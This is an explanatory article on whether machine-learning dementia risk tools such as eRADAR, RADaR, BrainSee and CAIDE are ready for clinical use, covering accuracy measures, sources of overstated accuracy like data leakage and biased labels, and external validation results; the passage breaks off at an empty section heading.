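# Are machine-learning dementia risk tools ready for routine clinical use? Validation, trials and the criteria for adoption

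## What is a dementia risk tool, and what counts as routine use?

A dementia risk tool is a model that uses data about a person to produce a probability, or a simple flag, for dementia. Some tools detect dementia that has not been diagnosed, and others predict it years ahead. The data can range from the answers to five questions to a brain scan. Researchers have built many such tools, increasingly with machine learning, but Newby, Orgeta and colleagues (2023) reviewed the field in *Artificial intelligence for dementia prevention* and concluded that no risk-profiling tools were being used in clinical practice.

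### Dementia and how doctors diagnose it

Dementia is a decline in memory and thinking that goes beyond normal ageing, interferes with everyday life and gets worse over time. Many diseases can cause it. Alzheimer's disease is the most common and contributes to 60–70% of cases, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Dementia* (2026). Other forms include vascular dementia and dementia with Lewy bodies (abnormal protein deposits inside nerve cells), and one person often has several forms at once. WHO reports that 57 million people had dementia in 2021 and that there are nearly 10 million new cases a year. There is no cure, but some drugs ease symptoms and good support helps patients and carers.

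Dementia is a state a person is in, and Alzheimer's disease is one cause of it. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared PrecivityAD2, which FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* classes as a blood test for amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. A positive result is evidence about a cause, but it does not establish that the person has dementia, since people can carry amyloid while living normally.

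Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is measurable decline in thinking or memory that does not yet prevent independent daily life. To distinguish it from dementia, a clinician therefore has to judge whether the patient can still handle tasks like paying bills and managing medicines independently. Some people with MCI develop dementia, while others stay as they are for years.

No single test is enough to diagnose dementia. Typically the patient or a relative notices a change and goes to a primary care doctor. That doctor can often diagnose dementia from a clinical evaluation, brief cognitive tests, laboratory tests and, if needed, a brain scan, according to the studies reviewed in *The Knowledge and Attitudes of Primary Care* (2022). A practical guide, *Diagnosis of Early Alzheimer's Disease* (2021), divides the work into four steps: detect, assess, diagnose and treat. A tool that searches for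 unrecognised dementia helps only with detection.

In the UK, the family doctor usually refers the patient to a specialist memory clinic, and the wait is long. The charity Alzheimer's Society puts the average time from first symptoms to diagnosis at 3.5 years (*Unlocking the door to diagnosis*, 2026). The share of patients who are scanned ranges from none at some English memory clinics to 90% at others.

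Many people with dementia never get a diagnosis. In England, 66.2% of people aged 65 or over who were thought to have dementia had a recorded diagnosis on 30 June 2026 (NHS England, *Primary Care Dementia Data, June 2026*, 2026). By October, the health service had reached its target of two-thirds (Pkhakadze, *NHS Reaches Record Dementia Diagnosis Target, Supporting 50,000 More Patients*, 2026). In Wales, the rate fell from 57.2% to 55.2% in a year (Price, *Dementia diagnosis rate falls in Wales*, 2026). For the United States, *Undiagnosed dementia and mortality among older adults* (2026) puts the undiagnosed share at nearly 40%, while *Evaluating Targeted Dementia Screening of High‐Risk Patients in Primary Care* (Barnes, Karliner and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at about half, and at 90% for MCI. In a Brazilian survey of 5,249 people aged 60 or over, 83.1% of those with dementia had no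 diagnosis, rising to 93.9% among those who could not read (*Inequities in Dementia Diagnosis*, 2026).

These numbers are less comparable than they look, because each depends on the method used to decide who has dementia. *Prevalence and progress of underdiagnosis of probable dementia* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the method matters. It cites earlier work in which nearly half of Europeans who met clinical criteria had no diagnosis. In its own data, from 19 countries, people counted as probable cases if they scored well below others of the same age, sex and education on a cognitive test. By this definition, roughly 87% of cases in 2011–2015 had no diagnosis, and 71% in 2015–2019 (raw counts, before weighting). The improvement may well be real, but some of the people counted as undiagnosed presumably did not have dementia, since a low test score alone does not establish it.

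### Three tasks that share a name

People use the term "dementia risk" for three quite different tasks, and they can easily mistake a good result on one for a good result on another.

One job of a dementia risk tool is to find people who already have dementia but have not been diagnosed. The best-studied example is eRADAR, the electronic health record Risk of Alzheimer's and Dementia Assessment Rule. An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file of diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and visits that a health service keeps on a patient. eRADAR searches that file for dementia-related symptoms, patterns of healthcare use and known risk factors, as its developers explain in *Patient and caregiver perspectives on a tool to increase recognition*. The patient does not have to answer questions or attend an appointment. Doctors call this case-finding, which means looking for disease among patients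 selected as likely to have it, whereas screening tests everyone. The Passive Digital Marker also works from the EHR, as Dublin, Barnes and Ling (2024) describe in *Increasing Dementia Detection in Health Care Systems*.

A second use of these tools is to predict which people already diagnosed with MCI will progress to dementia. BrainSee, made by the Californian company Darmiyan, does this for amnestic MCI, the form that affects memory. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *BrainSee*, lists the inputs: age, sex, two sets of cognitive and behavioural scores that the clinician supplies, and the volumes of brain tissue on a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan. The output is a score from 0 to 100. A score above 50 means the patient looks more like past patients who developed Alzheimer's dementia within five years than like those who did not, and a score below 50 means the reverse.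 Because the score measures resemblance, 80 does not mean an 80% chance of dementia. The FDA's terms also rule out using BrainSee to diagnose MCI.

The third job is to estimate risk years ahead in people who have no diagnosis and may be well. The Rapid Assessment of Dementia Risk (RADaR), a different tool from eRADAR, is a questionnaire that does this for older adults. It combines current age with five questions, which cover memory complaints, trouble handling finances, the current month, the room the person is in, and the recall of three words after a delay. It takes under ten minutes, according to *Derivation and validation of the Rapid Assessment of Dementia Risk (RADaR)*, and predicts dementia over the next three years. Not knowing the month is itself a sign of cognitive impairment, so RADaR probably works partly by detecting decline that has already begun. Other scores cover much longer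 periods, such as one that Kivipelto and colleagues published in 2006, cited by Newby and colleagues, for the risk of dementia over 20 years in middle-aged people.

The right response to a high score depends on the tool. A high eRADAR score is a reason to test the patient's memory soon, while a high 20-year score doesn't point to a current condition to diagnose, so the sensible response is to work on things like blood pressure, smoking and hearing loss. Checking a tool's results takes weeks for undiagnosed dementia, five years for BrainSee's forecast and decades for a midlife score. Accuracy also doesn't carry over from one use to another. BrainSee's results come from patients in whom specialists had already found amnestic MCI, so they don't show how accurate the software would be for everyone over 65 in a doctor's waiting room.

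### Points and learned models

RADaR is a points-based score. Each answer carries a fixed number of points, so anyone can see why a person scored high. The user adds up the points, and the total corresponds to a level of risk.

A machine-learning model also combines predictors, but an algorithm works out how to combine them from past patients' data. The model can use hundreds of variables and let the weight of one depend on another. For example, a run of missed appointments might count for more in an 80-year-old who used to attend every one. *Artificial intelligence for dementia* (Lyall, Kormilitzin and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence that machine learning predicts dementia better than standard clinical scores do. It adds that machine learning can reduce a large number of variables to the few that matter, and that the result may then look much like a points score.

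The difference matters less for testing than it may seem. Developers fit both kinds of tool to one group of people and hope they work for others, and both can fail when the new patients are older, poorer or have their records kept differently. Some tools involve no learning. One algorithm just checks the EHR for any of 114 diagnostic codes or a dementia drug. Knowing how a tool was developed doesn't tell a clinic what it needs to know before using it, which is how many cases the tool misses, how many false alarms it raises, and whether using it makes anyone better off.

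### The basic vocabulary of testing

That code-checking algorithm is a convenient example because the numbers are small. *An Electronic Health Record Algorithm's Performance to Identify Cognitive Impairment* uses a representative sample of 525 patients aged 65 or over from 59 primary care clinics. Trained staff read each patient's chart and found dementia or MCI in 45 of them.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags. The algorithm flagged 27 of the 45, so its sensitivity was 60%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool leaves unflagged. The algorithm left 471 of 480 unflagged, so its specificity was 98.1%. The percentages are the published ones, and the counts are calculated from them. If a developer lowers the score at which the tool raises a flag, it will usually catch more cases but also flag more healthy people.

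Both figures depend on the reference standard, the best available diagnosis against which researchers compare the tool's output. In this study, it was the staff's reading of the chart. A patient whose dementia no clinician had noticed or written down would have counted as healthy, and the algorithm would have been scored as correct for not flagging that patient. Such a standard would be close to useless for a tool meant to find *undiagnosed* dementia. eRADAR's developers used a better one, from a long-running research cohort in Washington State whose staff regularly assess every participant for cognitive impairment, whether or not a doctor suspects anything.

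The AUC, or c-statistic, is the chance that a tool ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. Suppose two people with dementia score 0.9 and 0.4, and three people without it score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six pairs with one person from each group, the tool ranks five correctly and one wrongly (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. *Testing eRADAR* (Dublin, Karliner and colleagues, 2024) reports AUCs of 0.79 to 0.84 for eRADAR. RADaR reached 0.82 to 0.86 at three years. The AUC measures only ranking, so 0.84 does not mean the tool is right 84% of the time. It also does not measure whether the predicted risks match real rates (calibration) or what share of flagged people have dementia (positive predictive value).

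A retrospective study tests a tool on data collected before anyone planned the study. BrainSee's main validation was retrospective. The company ran the software on old scans and test scores from 198 people with amnestic MCI at 27 North American sites, and compared its output with their known outcomes. Within five years, 118 had developed Alzheimer's dementia and 80 had not. The company excluded another 209 people who met the entry criteria because their outcomes were unclear, mostly for lack of five years of follow-up. Because the data were old, it could not go back and collect what was missing. In a prospective study, researchers fix the tool and the plan first, then recruit people and follow them. For BrainSee, that would mean freezing the software, enrolling people with MCI today, and trying to follow all of them for five years.

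The phrase "prospective cohort data" in a paper does not mean that the tool was tested prospectively. eRADAR, for example, was tested on data from a prospective study of ageing, which recruits people and then follows them. The test was retrospective because the study's staff had gathered the data before eRADAR existed.

External validation means testing a finished model on people from a different dataset, place or time than those it was built on. For example, a team might build a model on patients in Seattle and then run it unchanged on patients in San Francisco. Setting aside a fifth of the Seattle patients for testing would not count, because the same doctors wrote all the records in the same system.

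### Routine use

A tool is in routine use when ordinary staff in ordinary clinics run it on unselected patients, and a decision follows from its output. Each of these conditions excludes something that research studies commonly rely on.

Routine use can differ from a study in its patients, clinics and staff. BrainSee's validation excluded anyone with a past stroke, a seizure disorder, Parkinson's disease or a poor-quality scan, all of which are common among older people in memory clinics. A tool that needs an MRI scan is also of little help to an English service that doesn't scan its patients. When 15 clinicians with training in cognitive impairment tried BrainSee in a simulation, most completed all the critical tasks, but there were three errors in which the user misunderstood either the output or whom the software was for. Busier staff with less training would probably make more errors.

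Studies of accuracy leave out the decision more often than any other part. Even an accurate score cannot help anyone if nobody acts on it. In the eRADAR trials, patients with scores in the top 15–20% receive an invitation to a "brain health" visit, where they take a cognitive test and answer questions about mood and daily tasks. The results go to the patient and to the primary care doctor, who makes any diagnosis. A health service would be adopting this whole process, which can fail at any step, for instance if patients decline the invitation.

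Health services have begun to pay for tests under these conditions. In October 2026 the UK government announced that nine dementia technologies, including faster MRI scans and a remote cognitive assessment, would undergo real-world testing in the NHS with up to £80 million of support. Projects get further money only if they prove that they work, according to WebWire's *£80m challenge for faster, better dementia diagnosis launched* (2026).

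Evidence for a tool should build up in stages. Developers fit the model and test it on patients they held back, then they or, preferably, someone else validate it externally. Next, a silent-mode study runs the tool on live patients, without showing the output to anyone caring for them, to check that it works on real data as they arrive. A randomised trial then compares care with and without the tool. If patients do better with it, a health service can adopt the tool and keep monitoring it, since its accuracy can change as populations and record-keeping change. eRADAR has gone from model building through external validation to randomised trials. The FDA authorised BrainSee in January 2024 on the basis of its retrospective study, on condition that the company study it further after it went on the market.

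## Why do studies of past records overstate accuracy?

The main evidence for most dementia risk tools, including BrainSee, is retrospective. Old records are cheap and give researchers data on thousands of patients at once. But nobody collected those data to test a dementia tool, and the accuracy figures are usually higher than a clinic should expect. This happens for several reasons, some much easier to fix than others.

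### Samples in which half the people have dementia

One way to study an uncommon disease is a matched case-control study, which pairs each person who has the disease with a similar person who doesn't. *Advancing dementia identification using machine learning and real-world sequential health data* (2026) used New Zealand health records to compare 8,195 people with dementia with 8,195 matched controls. Its best model reached an AUC of 0.86, with a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 87.5%. The design is popular, and *Identifying dementia from cognitive footprints in hospital records among Chinese older adults*, for example, used the same one-to-one matching in Hong Kong.

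In New Zealand, about 4% of people aged 60 or over have dementia on record, according to *Machine learning in dementia risk identification using routinely collected data* (Gonzalez Prieto, Dobbie and colleagues, 2026). A model trained on a sample in which half the people have dementia will give ordinary patients probabilities that are far too high, unless someone corrects them. The published sensitivity and specificity imply that 85% of the people flagged in the study had dementia, but that share would be much lower among ordinary clinic patients, where dementia is less common.

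Sensitivity and specificity don't change just because the proportion of ill people changes, but they can still mislead because the design affects which ill and which healthy people the study includes. Cases tend to be people whose dementia was plain enough for someone to diagnose, and borderline patients, the ones a doctor most wants help with, are scarce. Matching controls to cases by age can make the AUC lower than it would be among unselected patients, because age can't help to tell the two groups apart. The New Zealand AUC could therefore be too high or too low as a guide to ordinary practice.

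Studies can also overstate accuracy when their controls are much younger than the people who develop dementia. *Five-year dementia prediction and decision support system based on real-world data* (2025) used records from the Johns Hopkins health system in Maryland. The 2,738 people later diagnosed with dementia were 74.7 years old on average, and the 139,437 controls were 58.5. The researchers left age out of the model, but blood tests, blood pressure and other illnesses all change with age, so the model could still use age indirectly. Some of its AUC of 0.795 therefore probably comes from distinguishing people in their seventies from people in their fifties. The researchers also trained and tested the model on equal numbers of people with and without dementia, and it was right 72.2% of the time. In the full sample, predicting that nobody would develop dementia would have been right 98.1%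 of the time.

### Diagnoses that are wrong or missing

A model can only be as good as the diagnoses it learns from, and health records are an imperfect source of diagnoses. *An Electronic Health Record Algorithm's Performance to Identify Cognitive Impairment* describes a simple rule, used in North Carolina, that looked for diagnostic codes and dementia drugs. The rule missed 18 of the 45 patients with dementia or MCI, and 9 of the 36 patients it flagged had neither. It was intended for recruiting patients to a trial and may be good enough for that.

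Many machine-learning studies use a rule of this kind to decide who has dementia. *Dual‐stream algorithms for dementia detection* (2025) found 22 earlier studies of algorithms for health records, and almost all relied on stand-ins such as codes or drugs. If those stand-ins are only as accurate as they were in North Carolina, 40% of impaired people are recorded as healthy, and a quarter of the recorded cases are not impaired. The real error could well be larger, because the North Carolina staff only read charts and nobody tested the patients.

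Suppose that 100 people in the training data have dementia and doctors have diagnosed 50 of them. The learning algorithm adjusts its weights so that those 50 score high and everyone else scores low, including the 50 undiagnosed people. Missed appointments and falls are common in both groups, so the algorithm gives them too little weight. It gives more weight to frequent visits and referrals, because the diagnosed people differ from the undiagnosed ones mainly in their contact with doctors. The model therefore partly predicts who gets diagnosed, and it will tend to give low scores to people with dementia who rarely see a doctor, who are the people it is most important for case-finding to reach.

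Testing the model on patients held back from training won't reveal this, because their labels come from the same rule. When the model flags someone with undiagnosed dementia, the researchers count a false alarm. Gonzalez Prieto and colleagues cite an estimate that 9.2% of New Zealanders aged 60 or over have dementia once undiagnosed cases are included. With 4% on record, that means roughly one in 18 people without a recorded diagnosis has the disease.

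Random label errors usually make a model look less accurate, but errors that follow the same pattern as the predictors make it look more accurate. *Predicting the onset of Alzheimer's disease and related dementia* (Schliep, Thornhill and colleagues, 2024) linked the health records of 4,206 older residents of Cache County, Utah, to a long-running study in which a panel of experts had decided who had dementia. With the experts' diagnoses as the outcome, the best of the main models had an AUC of 0.67. With diagnostic codes, which are less reliable, the AUC rose to 0.77–0.78. Schliep and colleagues point out that the medical predictors were codes too. People who see many doctors collect codes of every kind, including codes for dementia.

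A model can reach a good AUC when its labels are expert diagnoses. eRADAR also used expert diagnoses, and it reached 0.81 with 64 predictors, including medicines, blood pressure and use of healthcare, while the Cache County models had no prescriptions or vital signs. Papers often present AUCs measured against codes alongside AUCs measured against expert diagnoses, although the two aren't comparable.

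Some studies count people as having undiagnosed dementia if they are diagnosed later. Barnes, Benjamin and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Applied to Medicare Claims Data to Identify Older Adults*, used insurance claims from an average of about 837,000 older Americans a year. They assumed that anyone who received a first dementia diagnosis during a calendar year already had the disease on 1 January. This is reasonable for most of them because dementia develops slowly. However, anyone who had dementia all year without being diagnosed was counted as not having it.

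### Clues from a diagnosis already under way

Diagnosing dementia takes months, and in that time the patient's record gains entries from the diagnostic process, such as a memory complaint, a scan or a referral. A model given the record up to the day of diagnosis can use these entries and will score well, but the doctor who ordered the scan already suspected dementia.

In the New Zealand study, the key predictors included delirium assessments in hospital and referral to aged residential care. By the time somebody refers a patient to a care home for failing independence, a prediction adds little to what the family already knows. The same problem can affect predictions made years before diagnosis. Nori, Hane and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying incident dementia by applying machine learning*, tried to predict dementia four to five years ahead from US insurance claims. The top diagnosis codes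 in their model included memory loss and MCI, so some of these patients had already seen a doctor about their symptoms. Even with these codes, the AUC was only 0.693.

Researchers can measure how much these traces matter by hiding the last part of the record and testing again. Schliep and colleagues collect results from several teams that did this. In Florida, the AUC was 0.94 with data up to diagnosis, 0.91 with the last year hidden, 0.88 with three years hidden and 0.85 with five. In South Korea, it fell from 0.90 to 0.78 when the researchers hid a single year, while in a New York study it barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.75. Some decline is expected because the distant future is harder to predict. But dementia develops slowly, so a drop as large as the Korean one probably reflects the diagnostic process more than the disease.

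A model can still use memory complaints, as long as they would be in the record on the day the tool runs, for a patient whom nobody is investigating. For example, if a patient mentioned forgetfulness two years ago and nobody followed it up, a case-finding tool ought to use that.

### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage happens when information from the test set gets into the model's training. The best-known form in dementia research involves MRI brain scans. Each scan is a stack of flat images, or slices, and neighbouring slices from one person look nearly the same. If researchers divide the slices at random, most people will have slices in both the training set and the test set. The model can then do well on the test by recognising individual brains, scanners or head positions, without learning much about Alzheimer's disease.

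*Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (Wen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed more than 30 papers that used one type of image-recognition model and found that more than half may have suffered from leakage. *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (Yagis and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect by dividing the same scans into training and test sets in two ways. Accuracy was 94% when the scans were divided by slice, which let slices from one person appear in both sets, and 66% when all of a person's slices stayed in one set. Across four datasets of people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease, dividing by slice inflated accuracy by 29% to 55%, according to *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026). Yagis and colleagues also list published studies with clear leakage, including one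 that reported 98% accuracy from scans of 56 people.

Studies of brain-wave recordings can overstate accuracy in the same way. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (2024) cut recordings into short segments and divided them between training and test sets without regard to whose they were, so segments from the same person could end up in both. A model then identified Alzheimer's disease with 99.8% accuracy.

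A newer audit, *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025), sorted 44 studies by how likely leakage was. All of them used deep learning, the family of methods behind most image recognition.

| Risk of leakage | Studies | Range of accuracy | Mean accuracy | Tested on independent data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (each person on one side only) | 27 | 66–90% | 78.5% | 5 |
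| Moderate (description unclear) | 11 | 85–96% | 91.3% | 2 |
| High | 6 | 95–99% | 97.1% | 0 |

Leakage may not explain the whole pattern, because the studies used different data and tasks. Telling people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people is easier than predicting who will get it. The experiment by Yagis and colleagues is stronger evidence of leakage's effect, because it changed only how the data were split.

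Young and colleagues also report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, but the earlier figure comes from just three studies, so the size of the fall means little. The problem has not gone away. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) reports that about 31% of the studies it reviewed used slices or smaller patches of scans. Few of those that fed them to image-recognition models stated that they had divided the data by person. In the table of representative earlier work in *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification* (2026), none of the entries that split by slice alone mentions any control for leakage. An accuracy above 95% in this field is a reason to check how the researchers divided the data.

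### Volunteers, and people who disappear

Research on progression from mild cognitive impairment to dementia depends heavily on the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a study that shares its volunteers' scans, cognitive scores and laboratory results. *Limited generalizability and high risk of bias in multivariable models* (Vermeulen, Andersson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 62 studies of models for this task, 55 of which used ADNI. ADNI's participants are 87% white, and 85% have higher education. ADNI also excluded people with other illnesses linked to dementia, although the review cites a figure of around 40% for the share of real cases that follow from another disease. Such patients are harder to classify because a poor memory score could have several causes. Patients at specialist centres also decline faster than those in the community, so a model fitted to specialist-centre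 patients will tend to predict too much dementia elsewhere.

Many of the studies narrowed the sample further by keeping only people with complete data, usable scans or full follow-up. This changes the results because dropout isn't random: some people leave because their memory is failing, and others die. In the Medicare study, Barnes and colleagues excluded anyone who was in hospice care or died during the year. A tool in clinical use would have to score most of those people too, because nobody knows at the start of a year who will die during it.

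Requiring full follow-up also distorts the share of people who progress. In BrainSee's validation, a person who developed dementia in the second year had a known outcome and stayed in the sample, while a person who was stable for four years and then left was excluded. About 60% of the people who remained had progressed within five years, whereas Vermeulen and colleagues put the usual figure for MCI at up to 40%. BrainSee's patients had the memory-related form of MCI and came from research sites, so their rate might have been high anyway, but the exclusions probably raised it further.

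### How the 62 MCI studies rate

Of the 62 studies, 47 developed a model and tested it only on data from the same source. Another 11 developed a model and also validated it externally, and 4 validated an existing model. The count of 11 overstates the amount of external testing, because in 7 of those studies the researchers trained the model to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people and then tested it on people with MCI from the same cohort, ADNI. Researchers tested only four of the new models in a separate cohort.

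Vermeulen and colleagues rated every study with PROBAST, a standard checklist for bias in prediction research, and found all 62 at high risk overall. The checklist covers four domains:

- **Participants:** often high risk, mainly because of the exclusions described above.
- **Predictors:** often unclear, because papers did not explain who took the measurements or how.
- **Outcome:** often unclear. Many papers did not state whether the people who diagnosed dementia had already seen the predictors.
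- **Analysis:** high risk in every study.

In the outcome domain, bias can arise when a predictor is also part of the outcome's definition, which methodologists call incorporation bias. Many models use the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of memory and thinking, as a predictor. In ADNI, an MMSE score of 20 to 26 is also among the criteria for diagnosing Alzheimer's dementia. Someone who scores 27 today needs to lose only one point to meet that criterion, so the model is partly predicting a test score from an earlier score on the same test.

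The usual fault in the analysis domain was too many candidate predictors for too few cases. Under PROBAST, a study should have at least 20 people with the outcome per candidate, though statisticians still disagree about the exact threshold. Two of the studies each had 382 participants, of whom about 179 developed dementia, which is enough to consider eight predictors under this rule. Across the 62 studies, the number of candidates ranged from 3 to more than 1.8 million, where the candidates were individual points in a scan. With that many, some will match the outcome by chance. Only nine studies reported any measure of calibration.

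A high-risk rating does not prove that a result is wrong, and a checklist that all 62 studies fail doesn't help in choosing among them. PROBAST also doesn't capture how the published figures were selected. When a study tried several models, Vermeulen and colleagues recorded the best one, and they left out studies in which combining several kinds of data gave no improvement. The AUCs of 0.71 to 0.98 for models without external validation therefore come from models selected for doing well. Even so, machine learning did no better than older statistical methods, which fits poorly with the advantage over standard clinical scores that Lyall and colleagues reported.

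### What better analysis can repair

Leakage is the easiest flaw to fix, because researchers can prevent it with the data they have. *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (2026) describes checks that any team could copy. The researchers confirmed that no person or scan appeared on both sides of a split. They then deleted all visits after a given date for randomly chosen participants and reran the model. If an earlier prediction changed, the model must have used information from later visits.

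Researchers can also remove many of the clues left by a diagnosis under way, but this leaves fewer cases to study. The Johns Hopkins team dropped codes related to cognition and required at least six months between a patient's first visit and the diagnosis. Together with the five-year limit on the forecast, this cut the cases from 11,687 to 2,738. Some clues probably remained, since the model could still use cognitive test scores, and doctors mostly order those tests when they are worried about a patient's cognition.

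Researchers can correct for an artificial fifty-fifty sample if the full records still exist. They can train on balanced groups, then test on everyone and adjust the probabilities to the true rate. The Johns Hopkins team had all 142,175 patients and could have done this. If the records run until death, researchers can also keep people who died in the analysis and treat death as a separate outcome. For people who stopped attending, they can only make assumptions and check how much the results depend on those assumptions.

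Reanalysing past records cannot identify dementia that was never diagnosed. Researchers have to examine patients, including a random sample of those the tool did not flag, to find the cases it missed. This is slow and expensive, which is why few teams have done it. Unrepresentative volunteers pose a similar problem. Analysts can give extra weight to the few participants from an underrepresented group, but if a study excluded everyone with a given illness, researchers need to recruit people with that illness to learn how well the model works for them.

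## How well do the tools work in new populations?

Researchers have built over 100 dementia prediction models and externally validated 56 of them, at least in part (Stephan, Brain and colleagues, 2026, *Discriminative performance of externally validated dementia risk prediction models*). *External Validation of Dementia Risk Prediction Models* (Stephan, Brain and colleagues, 2025), which presented the group's early results, notes that none is endorsed for clinical use.

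### The pooled results

The 2026 review covers 36 studies that tested existing models on general populations and recorded who developed dementia at 60 or later. In 17 of them, the researchers had every variable a model needed. Fourteen models had at least two such tests, and for each one Stephan and colleagues averaged the AUCs in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to more precise results. Most of the 14 are points scores or simple formulas, but the model that Nori and colleagues trained on US insurance claims is an exception.

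The table shows eight of the results. The Brief Dementia Screening Indicator (BDSI) is a score for older people in primary care. CAIDE (Cardiovascular Risk Factors, Ageing and Dementia), which Kivipelto and colleagues published in 2006, estimates 20-year dementia risk for people in midlife. The Dementia Risk Score comes from British general practice and has separate versions for people under and over 80.

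| Tool | What it uses | Tests | Average AUC (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADaR | Age and five questions | 2 | 0.83 (0.80–0.86) | 0% |
| eRADAR | Health records | 2 | 0.81 (0.75–0.85) | 92% |
| Dementia Risk Score, ages 60–79 | General practice records | 5 | 0.79 (0.75–0.82) | 96% |
| RxDx-Dementia Risk Index | Diagnoses and prescriptions | 7 | 0.74 (0.71–0.77) | 99% |
| BDSI | Age, education, weight, diabetes, stroke, depression, daily function | 13 | 0.72 (0.69–0.75) | 87% |
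| Nori and colleagues' model | Insurance claims | 7 | 0.66 (0.64–0.68) | 94% |
| CAIDE | Seven midlife factors | 12 | 0.60 (0.55–0.64) | 95% |
| Dementia Risk Score, ages 80–95 | General practice records | 3 | 0.58 (0.54–0.61) | 93% |

RADaR and eRADAR rank highest, but each has had only two full tests. *Derivation and validation of the Rapid Assessment of Dementia Risk (RADaR)*, the paper that introduced RADaR, reports both of that tool's tests, in research cohorts of 1,308 and 998 people. eRADAR's tests were much larger, with 129,315 patients at Kaiser Permanente Washington and 13,444 at the University of California, San Francisco. Both are ordinary health systems, which counts in eRADAR's favour. However, one is in the state where its developers built it, and Barnes and colleagues ran the randomised trials in the same two systems, so how well eRADAR works elsewhere is still uncertain.

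Stephan and colleagues also checked how closely each test population resembled the one used to develop the model. RADaR, eRADAR and the Dementia Risk Score had close matches in region, age, length of follow-up and definition of dementia. The other models had moderate to large mismatches. So the tools with the highest averages mostly had the easier tests, and the gap between RADaR's 0.83 and BDSI's 0.72 doesn't show that RADaR would do better in the same clinic. BDSI has a much longer record, and its AUC has held up in a wider range of places.

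Results vary between studies by chance, even when a tool works equally well everywhere. The last column gives I², which estimates the share of the variation that chance does not explain. The RxDx-Dementia Risk Index, designed for people with diabetes and high blood pressure, has an I² of 99%. Its seven tests drew on databases of 2.5 million to 94 million patients, and with numbers this large, chance plays so little part that even modest real differences push I² towards 100%. The 99% therefore doesn't mean that the results were far apart, but the average is still a poor forecast for any one clinic. The interval of 0.71–0.77 shows how precisely researchers know the average, and the result in the next health service could easily fall outside it. RADaR's I² of 0% comes from only two results, too few to predict a third reliably.

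The studies themselves were better than the research on MCI. Using the same checklist as Vermeulen and colleagues, Stephan and colleagues rated only 5 of the 36 studies at high risk of bias and 6 as unclear, probably partly because testing a finished model involves no choice of predictors. However, there was little evidence that predicted risks match real rates, even for RADaR.

### Why CAIDE did so badly

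Kivipelto and colleagues built CAIDE on 1,409 Finns aged 39 to 64, followed for an average of 20 years, and it had an AUC of 0.77 in that group. Stephan and colleagues suggest four reasons for the fall to 0.60: the new populations were older, the follow-up was shorter, the studies diagnosed dementia differently, and risk factors may act differently in different places. All four probably contribute, but the evidence for age is strongest.

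CAIDE sorts people into three age bands: under 47, 47 to 53, and over 53. In a study of people over 65, everyone is in the top band, so a 66-year-old and a 90-year-old get the same points for age. Huque and Anstey (2026), in *Age specification matters*, tested the effect of the bands by fitting models that contained only age and sex to data from UK Biobank, a large study of British volunteers. The AUC was 0.78 with exact age and 0.64 with CAIDE's bands.

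The tools' other predictors are also weaker in older people. High blood pressure, high cholesterol and obesity predict dementia when doctors measure them in midlife. Pakpahan, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Development and validation of a dementia risk prediction model* that the link can vanish or reverse in later life, possibly because of treatment or because many of the people most affected have already died.

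Some of the tests followed people for only three to five years. Most people who develop dementia that soon are probably already declining, and CAIDE includes no questions about memory or daily tasks that could detect this. Definitions of dementia also varied. Huque and Anstey's data from Whitehall II, a study of British civil servants, relied on participants to report a diagnosis. *Dementia risk prediction in the general population* (Frentz, Marcolini and colleagues, 2025) also used self-reported diagnoses to test a different model, with four predictors, on 10,007 people in the Netherlands. People with dementia may not report it reliably, and many have not been diagnosed.

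Differences between countries seem less important for CAIDE. Its AUC was 0.54 in the Rotterdam Study, whose participants were also northern Europeans but were 55 or older. Huque and Anstey found a higher AUC of 0.68 in a US cohort, Atherosclerosis Risk in Communities, in which most participants were in their forties at the start and follow-up averaged 29 years.

Results can differ considerably even within one cohort. Stephan and colleagues cite AUCs of at least 0.70 for CAIDE in UK Biobank and Whitehall II, which they attribute to similar ages and follow-up. Huque and Anstey found AUCs of 0.60 in UK Biobank and 0.53 in Whitehall II. They limited UK Biobank to people aged 50 to 64, most of whom fall into CAIDE's top band, while an earlier analysis included everyone aged 38 to 73. Their Whitehall II estimate is imprecise (0.43–0.62) because few participants developed dementia.

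Age matters this much for other tools too. The UK Biobank Dementia Risk Score, a newer midlife tool, had an AUC of 0.80 in UK Biobank, compared with 0.79 for age and sex alone. Without age, the score's AUC was only 0.63. A high AUC from a study with a wide range of ages may therefore reflect little more than the higher rate of dementia among older people. A clinic whose patients are all in their late seventies should expect a lower AUC, and anyone offering it a tool should be able to show how much better the tool predicts dementia than age alone.

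The Dementia Risk Score failed in people over 80 even though the test populations closely resembled the one it was built for. Nearly everyone that age is at high risk, and Stephan and colleagues suspect that the usual risk factors no longer distinguish well between people who will develop dementia and those who won't. They suggest looking for early signs of decline in this group instead of predicting long-term risk. This is a serious gap because dementia is most common in this age group.

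### Tests that leave out part of the tool

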